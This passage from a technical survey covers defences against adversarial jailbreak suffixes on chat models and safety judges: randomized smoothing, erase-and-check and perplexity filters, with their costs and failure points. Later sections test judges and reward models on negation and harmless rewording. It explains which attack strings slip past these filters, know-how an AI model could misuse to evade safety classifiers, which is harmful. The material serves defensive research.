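To describe this fragility, they call a suffix k-unstable if it survives fewer than k replaced characters and fails with k or more. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that definition on the same two models and found no such threshold. The success rate fell gradually and never quite reached zero. For Llama 2, with k replacements scattered over the suffix, they fitted the curve

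success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This gives 31% for an intact suffix and 4% after six replacements. For a run of k neighbouring characters, the fitted curve is 0.165 · e^(−0.112k) + 0.043, which falls to 5% at k = 28. Scattered changes probably do more damage because nearly every one affects a different token, whereas 28 neighbouring characters belong to only a few tokens.

The curves are rough. The first implies that replacing a single character disables about 30% of working suffixes, and the second implies 8%. In a suffix of 100 characters, a random replacement would then stop the attack at somewhere between 8 and 30 positions, which is an estimate of the sensitivity at the attacked text, counted in characters.

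### A vote over altered copies

Randomized smoothing uses this fragility as a defence. It replaces a model's single verdict with a vote over randomly altered copies of the input. SmoothLLM, an early version for chat models, works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Alter a fixed share of the characters in each copy at random. This includes the request, because the defender doesn't know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one.
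3. Get the chat model's answer to each copy and have a judge decide whether the answer is harmful.
4. Return one of the answers that agree with the majority.

With a safety classifier, the third step is simpler, because the classifier's labels for the copies are the votes.

Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens, the defence alters each token with probability 0.1, and the suffix stops working after two or more changes. The chance of disarming it in one copy is

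1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 · 0.1 · 0.9¹⁹ = 1 − 0.122 − 0.270 ≈ 0.61.

A majority of 11 copies is disarmed with probability 0.77, and a majority of 101 copies with probability 0.99. The result depends heavily on the assumption about fragility:

| Chance of altering each token | Changes needed to disarm | One copy disarmed | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
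| 0.1 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.11 | under 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.93 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |

Because the defence takes a majority vote, adding copies makes it worse if the alterations disable the attack in a single copy less than half the time. Altering more tokens helps more than adding copies, but it also damages the request. For example, a judge can recognise "The cake is free of nuts" as safe only if "free" and "of" are both left unaltered. Both words remain in 81% of copies at an alteration rate of 0.1, but in only 49% at 0.3, so the majority vote then gives the wrong label. A defender can therefore alter fewer tokens when the correct label depends on more words.

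In Robey and colleagues' tests, the defense worked well against the attacks of that time. With more than six copies of the prompt and randomly replaced characters, the attack success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even with two copies and 10% of characters replaced, it fell from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama 2. Attacks that rewrite the request in readable language were harder to stop, and their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 only halved.

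The defence multiplies the number of queries by N and makes ordinary answers worse. With 5% of characters altered in 20 copies, Llama 2 and Vicuna each made about a quarter more mistakes on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

Some of the failures recorded in these experiments may have been errors by the judge. When Robey and colleagues altered 20% of the characters and used few copies, the measured attack success sometimes rose. The chat model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several judges are known to count that harmless reply as a successful attack.

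### Newer versions of smoothing

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the strict threshold with a probability. They assume that a suffix still works with probability at most ε once k or more of its characters have changed. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 are suffix, and the defence replaces 24. At least six replacements land in the suffix about 97% of the time. If the attack fails at least 95% of the time when that happens, it fails on any one copy of the prompt with a probability of at least about 0.93. They recommend ten copies to reach a 95% chance of a safe result, although by this formula three copies already give 98%.

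The formula treats every suffix as equally fragile, but the 5% of attacks that survive may come mostly from a few suffixes that work in nearly every copy. If so, adding more copies would not stop them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the defence, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random tokens instead of corrupting characters. They also fine-tuned the chat model, Llama 3 8B, on incomplete prompts so that it would cope better with the gaps. Their results for one common search attack were:

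| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.2% | 96.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 45.3% | 91.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 12.4% | 88.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 3.5% | 74.3% |
| Hidden tokens, 70% kept | 1.2% | 94.1% |
| Hidden tokens, 50% kept | 0.5% | 86.5% |
| Hidden tokens, 30% kept | 0.1% | 68.2% |

These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's text contradicts its tables in several places. Its mathematical guarantee also fails at the recommended setting, where each copy keeps 70% of the tokens. The guarantee requires most copies to contain none of the changed tokens, but at this setting a single changed token appears in 70% of copies and could swing the majority. Keeping only 10% of a long text would allow for up to six changed tokens, but the model then scored 34% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing yields 25%, compared with 68% when it kept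 70%.

### Checking a text with parts erased

Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check method gives a safety classifier a guarantee against adversarial suffixes. To guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it removes the last token of the text, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the classifier on every version. It labels the text harmful if the classifier labels any version harmful.

The guarantee holds because, if an attacker has added at most 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the bare request. A classifier that labels the bare request harmful will catch the attack, whatever the suffix contains and however the attacker found it. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the classifier's accuracy on bare harmful requests.

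That rate was 92% when Kumar and colleagues prompted Llama 2 to act as the classifier, and 100% for DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained for the task. The method also labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The researchers tested on one set of harmful requests and a set of safe prompts they generated, so a classifier in real use might do worse on both kinds of prompt.

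Any one of the 21 versions can cause a false alarm, so if each version of a safe prompt had an independent 1% chance of causing one, erase-and-check would wrongly flag 19% of safe prompts. DistilBERT did much better, probably in part because its training data included shortened safe prompts. Some false alarms are unavoidable, though. "The cake contains nuts made of sugar" is safe, but removing its last three words leaves "The cake contains nuts", which a good judge must label unsafe. Erase-and-check works best when adding words rarely makes an unsafe text safe, which is more plausible for harmful requests than for menus.

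The cost depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. For a text of 100 tokens with up to 20 additions, the numbers are:

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check | Time at 1,000 texts per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the end | 21 | 0.02 seconds |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 | 1.8 seconds |
| Scattered through the text | about 7 × 10²⁰ | about 22 billion years |

A variant that needs less compute checks only a random sample of the versions. When it checked 30% of them, it detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with suffixes from one search method, but it loses the full check's guarantee.

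Smoothing can also provide guarantees, and these cover more kinds of edit. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random tokens from each copy of a text and adjusts the deletion rate to the text's length. Suppose a classifier gives the right label to a share p of the copies of a clean text, and the deletion rate is ψ. If an attacker inserts r tokens and the deletion rate stays the same, all the inserted tokens are deleted from a copy with probability ψʳ, so the classifier labels at least a share ψʳ · p of the copies correctly. With p = 0.95 and ψ = 0.9, the right label still has a majority after up to six insertions.

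For a 20-token suffix, the deletion rate would have to be about 97%. That would leave about three tokens of a 100-token text, too few for a classifier to judge the request. Erase-and-check avoids this loss because only one version, rather than a majority, has to reveal the harmful request.

*AdaptDel* reports certified regions, meaning sets of texts with a guaranteed label, that are up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier methods. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this corresponds to roughly five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of texts within reach by several million. The tests used general text classifiers, not safety classifiers.

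Erase-and-check could be adapted to reward models by using the lowest reward among the shortened versions. A suffix within the length limit could never raise that minimum above the reward of the bare answer. But a good answer cut off mid-sentence may score badly, so using the minimum could also change the ranking of answers that have no adversarial suffix, which would need testing.

### Filters for improbable text

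A perplexity filter ignores meaning and measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, the filter calculates

log perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

and flags the text if the result exceeds a cut-off. If the model gives each token of an ordinary request a probability of 0.1, the request scores 2.3. If it gives each token of a gibberish suffix a probability of 0.0001, the suffix scores 9.2. A 20-token request with a 20-token suffix then averages 5.8, but a 480-token request with the same suffix averages only 2.6. To catch suffixes in long texts, some filters calculate the average separately for short windows, such as ten tokens at a time.

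*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of filter with five chat models. At most 1% of prompts with a searched suffix passed the whole-text filter, and none passed the windowed one. But the whole-text filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, the windowed filter produces about 89 false alarms for each attack it catches. Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

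*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable strings in emails but poorly on readable attacks. Code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to have high perplexity, so such filters may flag them by mistake.

Fluent strings and strings optimised against a particular defence tend to get past these defences more often than the gibberish used in most tests. The evidence from 2026 is thin. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a method that produces more natural strings got past SmoothLLM 8.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the usual search. Against the perplexity filter, where fluency should help most, it did slightly worse than the usual search, at 41% compared with 45%. Their filter also let through far more attacks than Jain and colleagues' did, and the two teams set their cut-offs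 differently.

### Between one token and the next

A model represents each token as a vector, which can be changed by any amount, but text can only change in discrete steps. Replacing "nuts" with "oats" swaps one embedding for another, and there is no way to type a vector in between.

Small moves in embedding space are effective because there are so many numbers to adjust. As an invented example, suppose each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token suffix has 81,920. If changing any one of them by 0.001 in the right direction raises a judge's score by 0.00001, changing all of them raises it by about 0.82, assuming the small effects add up. Each token moves by only 0.001 · √4,096, or 0.064, whereas two ordinary embeddings of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart. The nearest real token to each moved vector is usually the original one, so rounding to real tokens undoes the attack.

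Searching for text therefore takes much more computation than searching for a harmful change to an image. Jain and colleagues note that one to five gradient computations are enough to attack an image classifier, and they estimate that attacks on language models take 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation.

The difference between continuous inputs and tokens also affects robustness guarantees. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu et al., 2026) studies a safety filter for text combined with images. For continuous inputs such as images, smoothing adds random noise with standard deviation σ and takes a majority vote over the noisy copies. If a share p of the copies receive the right label, no change shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the decision, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability.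 For example, p = 0.9 gives a radius of 1.28σ. Tokens have no equally simple formula because their noise is discrete, so the proof has to add up separate cases.

Their work also includes an example of too much noise. Some memes are harmful only because of how the text and picture combine, much as the two words do in the "free of" example. When the researchers applied another method, which keeps only random parts of the text and picture, the filter detected the harm too rarely to guarantee even one verdict, whatever share they kept.

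Smoothing can also add noise to a text's embeddings, as in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025). But Huang and colleagues point out that a guarantee in embedding space typically doesn't cover even one edit to the text. One likely reason is that inserting a token shifts every later token by one position, which can greatly change the embedding at each of those positions.

### Are high-frequency features to blame?

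Adding an adversarial suffix to a text produces an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model fail. Researchers disagree about why such inputs fool models. One explanation is that models rely on high-frequency features, which in images are fine pixel-to-pixel patterns that people hardly notice.

The best evidence that adversarial examples exploit useful features comes from an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). A new classifier was trained only on images that had been altered to fool an existing classifier and given the wrong labels to match. For example, a bird altered to pass as a bicycle would be labelled "bicycle", and a bicycle altered to pass as a bird would be labelled "bird". The new classifier still performed well on normal photographs, so the alterations must contain patterns that help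 to distinguish the real classes. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Similarly, a single adversarial suffix can work on many requests and several chat models. But shared errors don't prove that models rely on the same useful features, because models could also develop the same flaw independently.

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) supports a different explanation. Their network had to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, data with no fine texture. After training on a million points, it made no errors on ten million new ones. Yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so it would misclassify some points on both spheres. In a space with many dimensions, a model can be right almost everywhere and still have a badly placed boundary, which a deliberate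 search will find.

The reliance on fine patterns may be mostly a trait of convolutional networks, an older design for image models. When shape and texture point to different answers, people follow the shape 96% of the time. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters did so 87% of the time, a record for models in 2023. It isn't clear whether this was due to size alone or to changes in design and training. Such models still have adversarial examples, though these may look less strange to people.

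If the problem is mainly fine patterns, training a model on altered images should help. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) trained image classifiers this way and then looked for small changes that still fooled them. Changes of size 30, on a scale where two typical photographs are about 130 apart, fooled the classifiers and also changed what people reported seeing in a brief glimpse. Random changes of the same size did not affect what people reported. The trained classifiers' remaining weaknesses therefore overlapped with those of human vision, which suggests that this training can remove many of the weaknesses people don't share.

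Critics object that this doesn't fix the underlying problem, since the trainer has to specify in advance which alterations an attacker may use. It also assumes that every input within a certain distance of an example has the same true label. That is reasonable for faint pixel noise but not for text, where adding the word "not" can change the correct label. Others doubt that every category has a smooth boundary. If tiny changes can reverse the true label almost anywhere, no model will be right near all of those places. One reply is that a complicated boundary can still be learned, and that the errors come from current training methods.

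For text, "high-frequency" needs a different definition. In the Fourier expansion of a Boolean function, a high-frequency term depends jointly on many positions. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's curve fits this definition fairly well. Apart from a small constant, it falls by the same factor with every replacement, as if each one had an independent 31% chance of breaking the attack. A string that works only while many of its parts are intact would produce this pattern, but a mixture of sturdy and fragile suffixes might too. Cheng and colleagues say their training teaches a model to ignore high-frequency perturbations, but attack success rates alone can't confirm this.

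### Close in embedding space, far in edits

Adversarial suffixes are not sharp by edit distance on short requests, because the suffix can be longer than the rest of the prompt. Adding 20 tokens to a 1,000-token answer lengthens it by only 2%, so a long response with a suffix could still count as close to the same response without it. In both cases the failure is narrow, since a few scattered changes usually undo it. Planted triggers, by contrast, tend to be short additions that keep working when the rest of the input changes.

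A failure found by moving embeddings freely can be sharp under token-embedding distance, but the embeddings may not correspond to any text. If the suffix is made of real tokens, the token-embedding distance between the text with and without it is undefined, as it is for any insertion. Sentence-embedding distance shrinks as the rest of the text gets longer, as it does with triggers, but adding a 20-token suffix to a 20-token request still moves the average embedding halfway from the request's average to the suffix's.

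Sensitivity, the number of single edits that change the verdict, depends on the starting text. Many single edits to the attacked prompt restore the right verdict. The suffix adds nothing to the sensitivity at the bare request, because no single edit can produce a 20-token suffix. Average sensitivity over ordinary texts is close to zero, as it is for any rare failure.

A tester who makes single edits to ordinary requests will therefore miss adversarial suffixes. Altering or erasing parts of a suspicious text once it arrives works much better. For safety classifiers, the best support for this is Kumar and colleagues' guarantee, which doesn't depend on suffixes being fragile. The measurements of how quickly suffixes break come from chat models, and a suffix optimised against a classifier or reward model may be more or less fragile.

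## Paired-text tests of negation and harmless rewording

Single edits to ordinary texts rarely uncover an adversarial suffix, but they are the natural way to look for a negation flip, because the failing text differs from its counterpart by one inserted word. A tester who knows the true labels of both texts can check the judge on that pair with two queries.

Paired-text tests use two kinds of pair. In the first, a tiny edit changes the meaning, such as adding "not" to "The cake is free of nuts", so the verdict should change. These pairs detect over-smooth judges. The second kind detects over-sharp judges by changing the wording but not the meaning. For example, the verdict should stay the same when "The cake is free of nuts" becomes "There are no nuts in the cake".

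### Why a judge needs both tests

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, describe a judge by two numbers:

S is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and R is the share of meaning-changing edits that change the verdict.

A perfect judge has S = 1 and R = 1. A judge that always answers "safe" has S = 1 and R = 0, one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1, and one that tosses a coin has 0.5 for both. The paper reports S and R separately because their average is 0.5 for all three useless judges. The paper also proves that every combination of S and R is possible, so a judge could pass every rewording test and still miss every negation.

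Tests that change a text's meaning also need edits that preserve it as a control. *LexFlip* (September 2026) makes edits such as replacing "must" with "may" in legal text, but acknowledges that it has no meaning-preserving paraphrases. Without them, a tester can't tell whether a system reacted to the new meaning or would have reacted to any edit.

One failing text can also count as either kind of error. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows that the two errors differ only in the choice of reference point. Suppose a judge calls "The cake is not free of nuts" safe. The judge is over-smooth if this text is compared with "The cake is free of nuts", which is one word away and which it correctly calls safe. It is over-sharp if the text is compared with "The cake contains nuts", which is four words away and which it correctly calls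 unsafe. A paired test determines which error is counted by fixing the comparison text in advance.

### Judges that miss a changed claim

HateCheck, a 2021 test suite for hate-speech detectors, includes hateful sentences that negate something positive and harmless sentences that negate something hateful. A detector that reacts only to hateful words will flag the harmless sentences, so an over-smooth judge can raise false alarms as well as miss harm.

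Chen and colleagues offer some of the most direct evidence on current judges. They tested seven general language models instructed to act as judges, rather than reward models or classifiers trained for the job. The models graded whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, such as from one river basin to all basins, and others stated the claim more strongly, such as by removing "may".

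Three people compared the two versions of each claim without knowing which was the edit. The researchers kept an edit only if most of them read it as intended, which left 246 meaning-changing edits and 96 harmless ones. They then set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. These are averages over the seven judges:

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
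| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger quantifier | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extension to another domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | Yes | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general property | Yes | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | Yes | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Yes | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | No | 8.4% |
| Tone changed | No | 5.3% |
| Format changed | No | 2.9% |

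Overall, the judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits (S = 0.945) and changed it after 31.9% of meaning-changing edits (R = 0.319). The most responsive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56% of the meaning-changing edits, and Llama 4 Scout did so after 9%. Some of these changes may reflect instability, since 5.5% of verdicts also changed after harmless edits. However, a judge with a coarse grading scale may detect a change in meaning and still give the same grade. Most of the seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so larger ones might do better.

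None of these edits is a negation. A judge could miss most claims exaggerated by removing "may" but catch most claims reversed by adding "not". For reward models, the closest result to a negation test comes from Christian and colleagues, who changed one word in their prompts from "best" to "worst". This only partly reversed the rankings.

### Answers that survive a "not"

Large-scale measurements of negation itself come from text generation, where a model writes an answer instead of giving a verdict. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues built 105,048 examples from six sets of questions about facts, logic and images, inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question. A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should name something else for "What is not the capital of Spain?"

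The researchers looked only at questions that a model had first answered correctly. Across eight models, the answer changed in 28.9% to 62.6% of these cases:

| Model | Answers that changed under negation |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% |

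When the models did change their answer, the new one was usually of the right kind, such as another city. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models changed their answers more often. But the surer a model was of its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer under negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also found much lower accuracy on negated prompts, although the negation shifted the models' probabilities in a consistent direction.

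These percentages are not error rates for judges. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so some models may have read the "not" as a mistake and answered the usual question. Generating an answer is also harder than judging in one respect, because the model has to find a suitable alternative, while a judge with two labels only has to switch to the other.

Both tasks require the model to give up the output it would have produced without the "not". If the link with confidence carries over to judges, they would miss negations most often in sentences such as "The cake is free of nuts", where the original verdict is easy. A test that includes only borderline sentences would then underestimate the problem. These tests also use a single negation, which is simpler than tracking whether the number of stacked negations is odd or even.

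### Sentence embeddings of opposite instructions

A negation flip changes one word, so it is sharp under edit distance, and it is usually sharp under sentence-embedding distance too. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) gives a medical example with two instructions, one to withhold a study drug from anyone who reports chest tightness and the other to administer it. Their sentence embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9608, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

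The pair comes from an audit of a drift guard, a check that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. Their similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, so the guard missed all of them. It also raised no alarm on 15 faithful rewrites, which scored from 0.869 to 0.993.

Frias cites a 2019 study by Blagec and colleagues that found the same pattern. Sentences paired with their negations or opposites had average similarities of 0.93 to 0.999, higher than pairs that were similar in meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a single example, a sentence about research grants. Changing "may" to "may very well" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

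Cosine similarity makes such changes look smaller than they are. For two vectors of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cosine similarity),

so the two drug instructions are √(2 · 0.0392), or 0.28, apart. The drift guard would raise an alarm only beyond 0.89. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the effect of "not" on short phrases in the text encoders of models that match text with images. It moved the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction from phrase to phrase. If the length stays the same, a move of that size still leaves a similarity of 0.95.

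The embeddings therefore encode negation, but it has little effect on their cosine similarity. One reason is that the underlying notion of similarity is mainly about topic, according to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), and the two drug instructions have the same topic.

Another reason is that people usually reverse an instruction by adding or changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's texts, about 72% of all the distinct words in an original and its natural reversal appeared in both, compared with about 6% for an original and its full restatement. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 comparisons.

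Frias points out that that comparison mixes meaning with wording, so he also built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases overlapped equally with the original. The reversal then moved the embedding further than the paraphrase did in 29 of 36 comparisons. With the two best encoders, a random paraphrase scored higher than a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time, where 50% is chance. The encoder in the drift guard was at chance. The sample is small, with ten pairs for each combination and labels from one person, but it suggests that the choice of encoder matters a great deal.

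Even a good encoder doesn't provide a usable cut-off. The best cut-off differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between texts with high and low word overlap, and a filter can't distinguish these cases by the cosine alone. At five cut-offs that Frias took from existing software and vendors' advice, accuracy averaged over the two classes never exceeded 70%, and the median was 52.5%.

Researchers running paired tests often use embedding similarity to check that an edit is harmless. This check will accept a paraphrase that has lost its "not", so a judge that correctly changes its verdict will appear too sensitive to harmless rewording.

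### Harmless changes to reward-model inputs

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten of the best open reward models of the time on changes to the text that should not affect their rankings. They started from RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and applied 28 kinds of change. Some put the text into a fixed template, for example by adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitate real input, with paraphrases, typos or a round trip through another language. The rest are each specific to one subject, such as code, mathematics or safety.

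The researchers looked at rankings because a change to a response can legitimately lower its score. For example, a response full of stray quotation marks is slightly worse, but if the marks surround both responses, the better one should still rank higher.

Accuracy fell for every model size and type, and some changes pushed it below 50%, the accuracy of guessing. The most accurate of the seven reward models that output a score lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. Even when a ranking stayed the same, the scores often changed a lot.

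A test of answer formats shows how such errors arise. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct response puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model's scores must have depended partly on format, which the original test could not have revealed.

Chen and colleagues found similar shortcuts elsewhere in RewardBench. A simple predictor using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the better response in 62% of pairs. Always choosing the shorter response was correct in 60% of pairs. High accuracy on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge responds to meaning.

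Safety judges can also react to harmless changes in their instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) rearranged the written policy that a language model applies when it labels a text. Moving the exceptions to the front, with no change in content, flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the variation between repeated runs. GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts on a repeated run, even with the same inputs and instructions and its randomness setting at zero. A paired test should therefore include pairs of identical texts, so that the tester can subtract the verdict changes that occur at an edit distance of zero.

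Some of the losses in *reWordBench* may be correct responses to altered meaning. One of the changes deletes a random word, which could be "not". The researchers required a sentence-embedding similarity of at least 0.7 for that change and two others, but all 56 broken instructions in Frias's audit would have passed that check with his encoder.

People don't always agree on which rewordings are harmless. Chen and colleagues first tried padding sentences with phrases such as "as is well known" and adding explanations. In 67% of the sentences edited in these ways, most annotators thought the claim had changed, since "as is well known" asserts something that the evidence doesn't support. Filtering out such phrases cut this share to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about the added explanations, and the researchers dropped both kinds of edit.

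### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a response y with a target score s, and a paraphrase ỹ written by a language model, the training minimises

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term penalises any gap between a response's score and its target. The second penalises any gap between the scores of the response and its paraphrase, and the researchers set its weight α to 10. If a response scores exactly its target of 0.8 but its paraphrase scores 0.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 10 · (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.9.

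The table gives ranking accuracy on the original texts and on the altered ones, averaged over the changes that apply:

| Category | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
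| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Training only on paraphrases of responses reduced the loss from alteration in every category, by about half in the two chat categories. It also helped with very different changes, such as stray text and altered formats. This robustness also seems useful when a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. Another language model rated the paraphrase-trained model's picks better in up to 59% of comparisons.

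The training also lowered accuracy on the original texts by 1.7 to 5.7 points, and in the safety category the new model did worse on the altered texts as well. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained no safety examples, but they also note that the data contained no code or mathematics, and accuracy on altered texts rose in those categories.

The size of the accuracy loss is a poor measure of quality by itself, because a reward model that gives every response nearly the same score has very little accuracy to lose. The lower accuracy on original texts could mean that paraphrase training made the model slightly over-smooth, but checking that would require edits that change meaning, and all of *reWordBench*'s edits are supposed to be harmless.

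### The limit on invariance

However a developer trains a judge, there is a logical limit on how much it can ignore. Let f be the judge, g the true label and d any measure of distance, and suppose that f never changes within a distance r:

If a judge f gives the same output to any two texts x and x′ whose distance d(x, x′) is at most r, and the correct outputs g(x) and g(x′) differ for one such pair, then the judge is wrong on at least one text in that pair.

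Under edit distance, a chain of single edits connects any two texts, so a judge whose verdict never changes after one edit gives every text the same verdict. A judge that gives different verdicts to different texts can be invariant to all small edits around some texts, but not around all of them.

Randomized smoothing provides this kind of local guarantee, which can guarantee a wrong label. If a smoothed judge correctly labels "The cake is free of nuts" as safe, and the guarantee covers one inserted word, the judge must also label "The cake is not free of nuts" as safe.

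Choosing a better radius doesn't help much. "The cake is free of nuts" is seven word edits from the rewording "There are no nuts in the cake" but only one from its own negation, so a radius large enough to cover the rewording also covers the negation. Excluding the negation requires a radius of less than one edit, which covers no edits at all.

### Evidence from images

Jacobsen and colleagues showed that an image classifier can ignore large changes to an image. They built a network that could also run backwards, from its outputs to an image. The classifier used only some of these outputs, the logits, to determine the class. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. They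 found the same weakness in a standard network by searching for images with matching logits.

They blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. If a few features are enough to predict the label on the training data, the network can ignore the others. A judge trained on menus where "free of nuts" always means safe could predict the labels without learning to detect a "not".

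These images could differ completely from the originals, but Tramèr and colleagues studied small changes. In the experiment that turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, they altered digits until people read them differently, then compared the classifiers' answers with people's. With a median of 25 altered pixels, an ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of the digits whose label had changed, while five networks designed to withstand small perturbations agreed on only 27% to 58%. Agreement fell further when the researchers trained networks to withstand larger perturbations.

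A proof showed that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 in the brightness of each pixel could alter one network's label. On 100 digits that an algorithm had altered within this limit, the network kept the original label 96 times, but its label matched people's reading only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it matched 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the label would stay the same, even if people now read a different digit.

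The networks agreed with people more often when they were also trained on rotated and shifted digits. These changes don't alter a digit's identity, so the training already taught a form of invariance in chosen directions. The networks that withstood large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

### The trade-off in text

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, ran a comparable test on text, with two language models from 2018 and 2019, BERT and RoBERTa. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. To find over-sharp errors, they searched for synonym swaps that changed the model's answer. To find over-smooth ones, they replaced one word with its antonym and looked for answers that stayed the same. The results for BERT were:

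| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Fooled by synonyms | Fooled by an antonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Random synonym swaps | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Searched synonym attacks | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Random synonym swaps made BERT's predictions much more stable under rewording but somewhat less sensitive to changes in meaning. The share of cases in which an antonym fooled the model rose more in RoBERTa, from 56% to 67%. BERT's ordinary accuracy barely changed, so a developer who measured only accuracy and robustness to synonyms would have missed its reduced sensitivity to meaning.

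The effect resembles the one in images, but the two-line proof doesn't imply it. The proof applies to a judge that ignores every change within a radius, and training on synonyms doesn't require that. A model could in principle ignore all synonym swaps and react to all antonyms. The antonym errors rose because the models generalized from ignoring synonym swaps to ignoring other small changes. Training on searched attacks, the third row of the table, hardly had this effect.

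Balanced training makes a synonym version and an antonym version of each training text. It adds a term to the loss that pulls the model's internal representation of the synonym version towards that of the original and pushes that of the antonym version away. The model made fewer errors on both synonyms and antonyms than after normal training, but more errors on synonyms than after training on synonyms alone.

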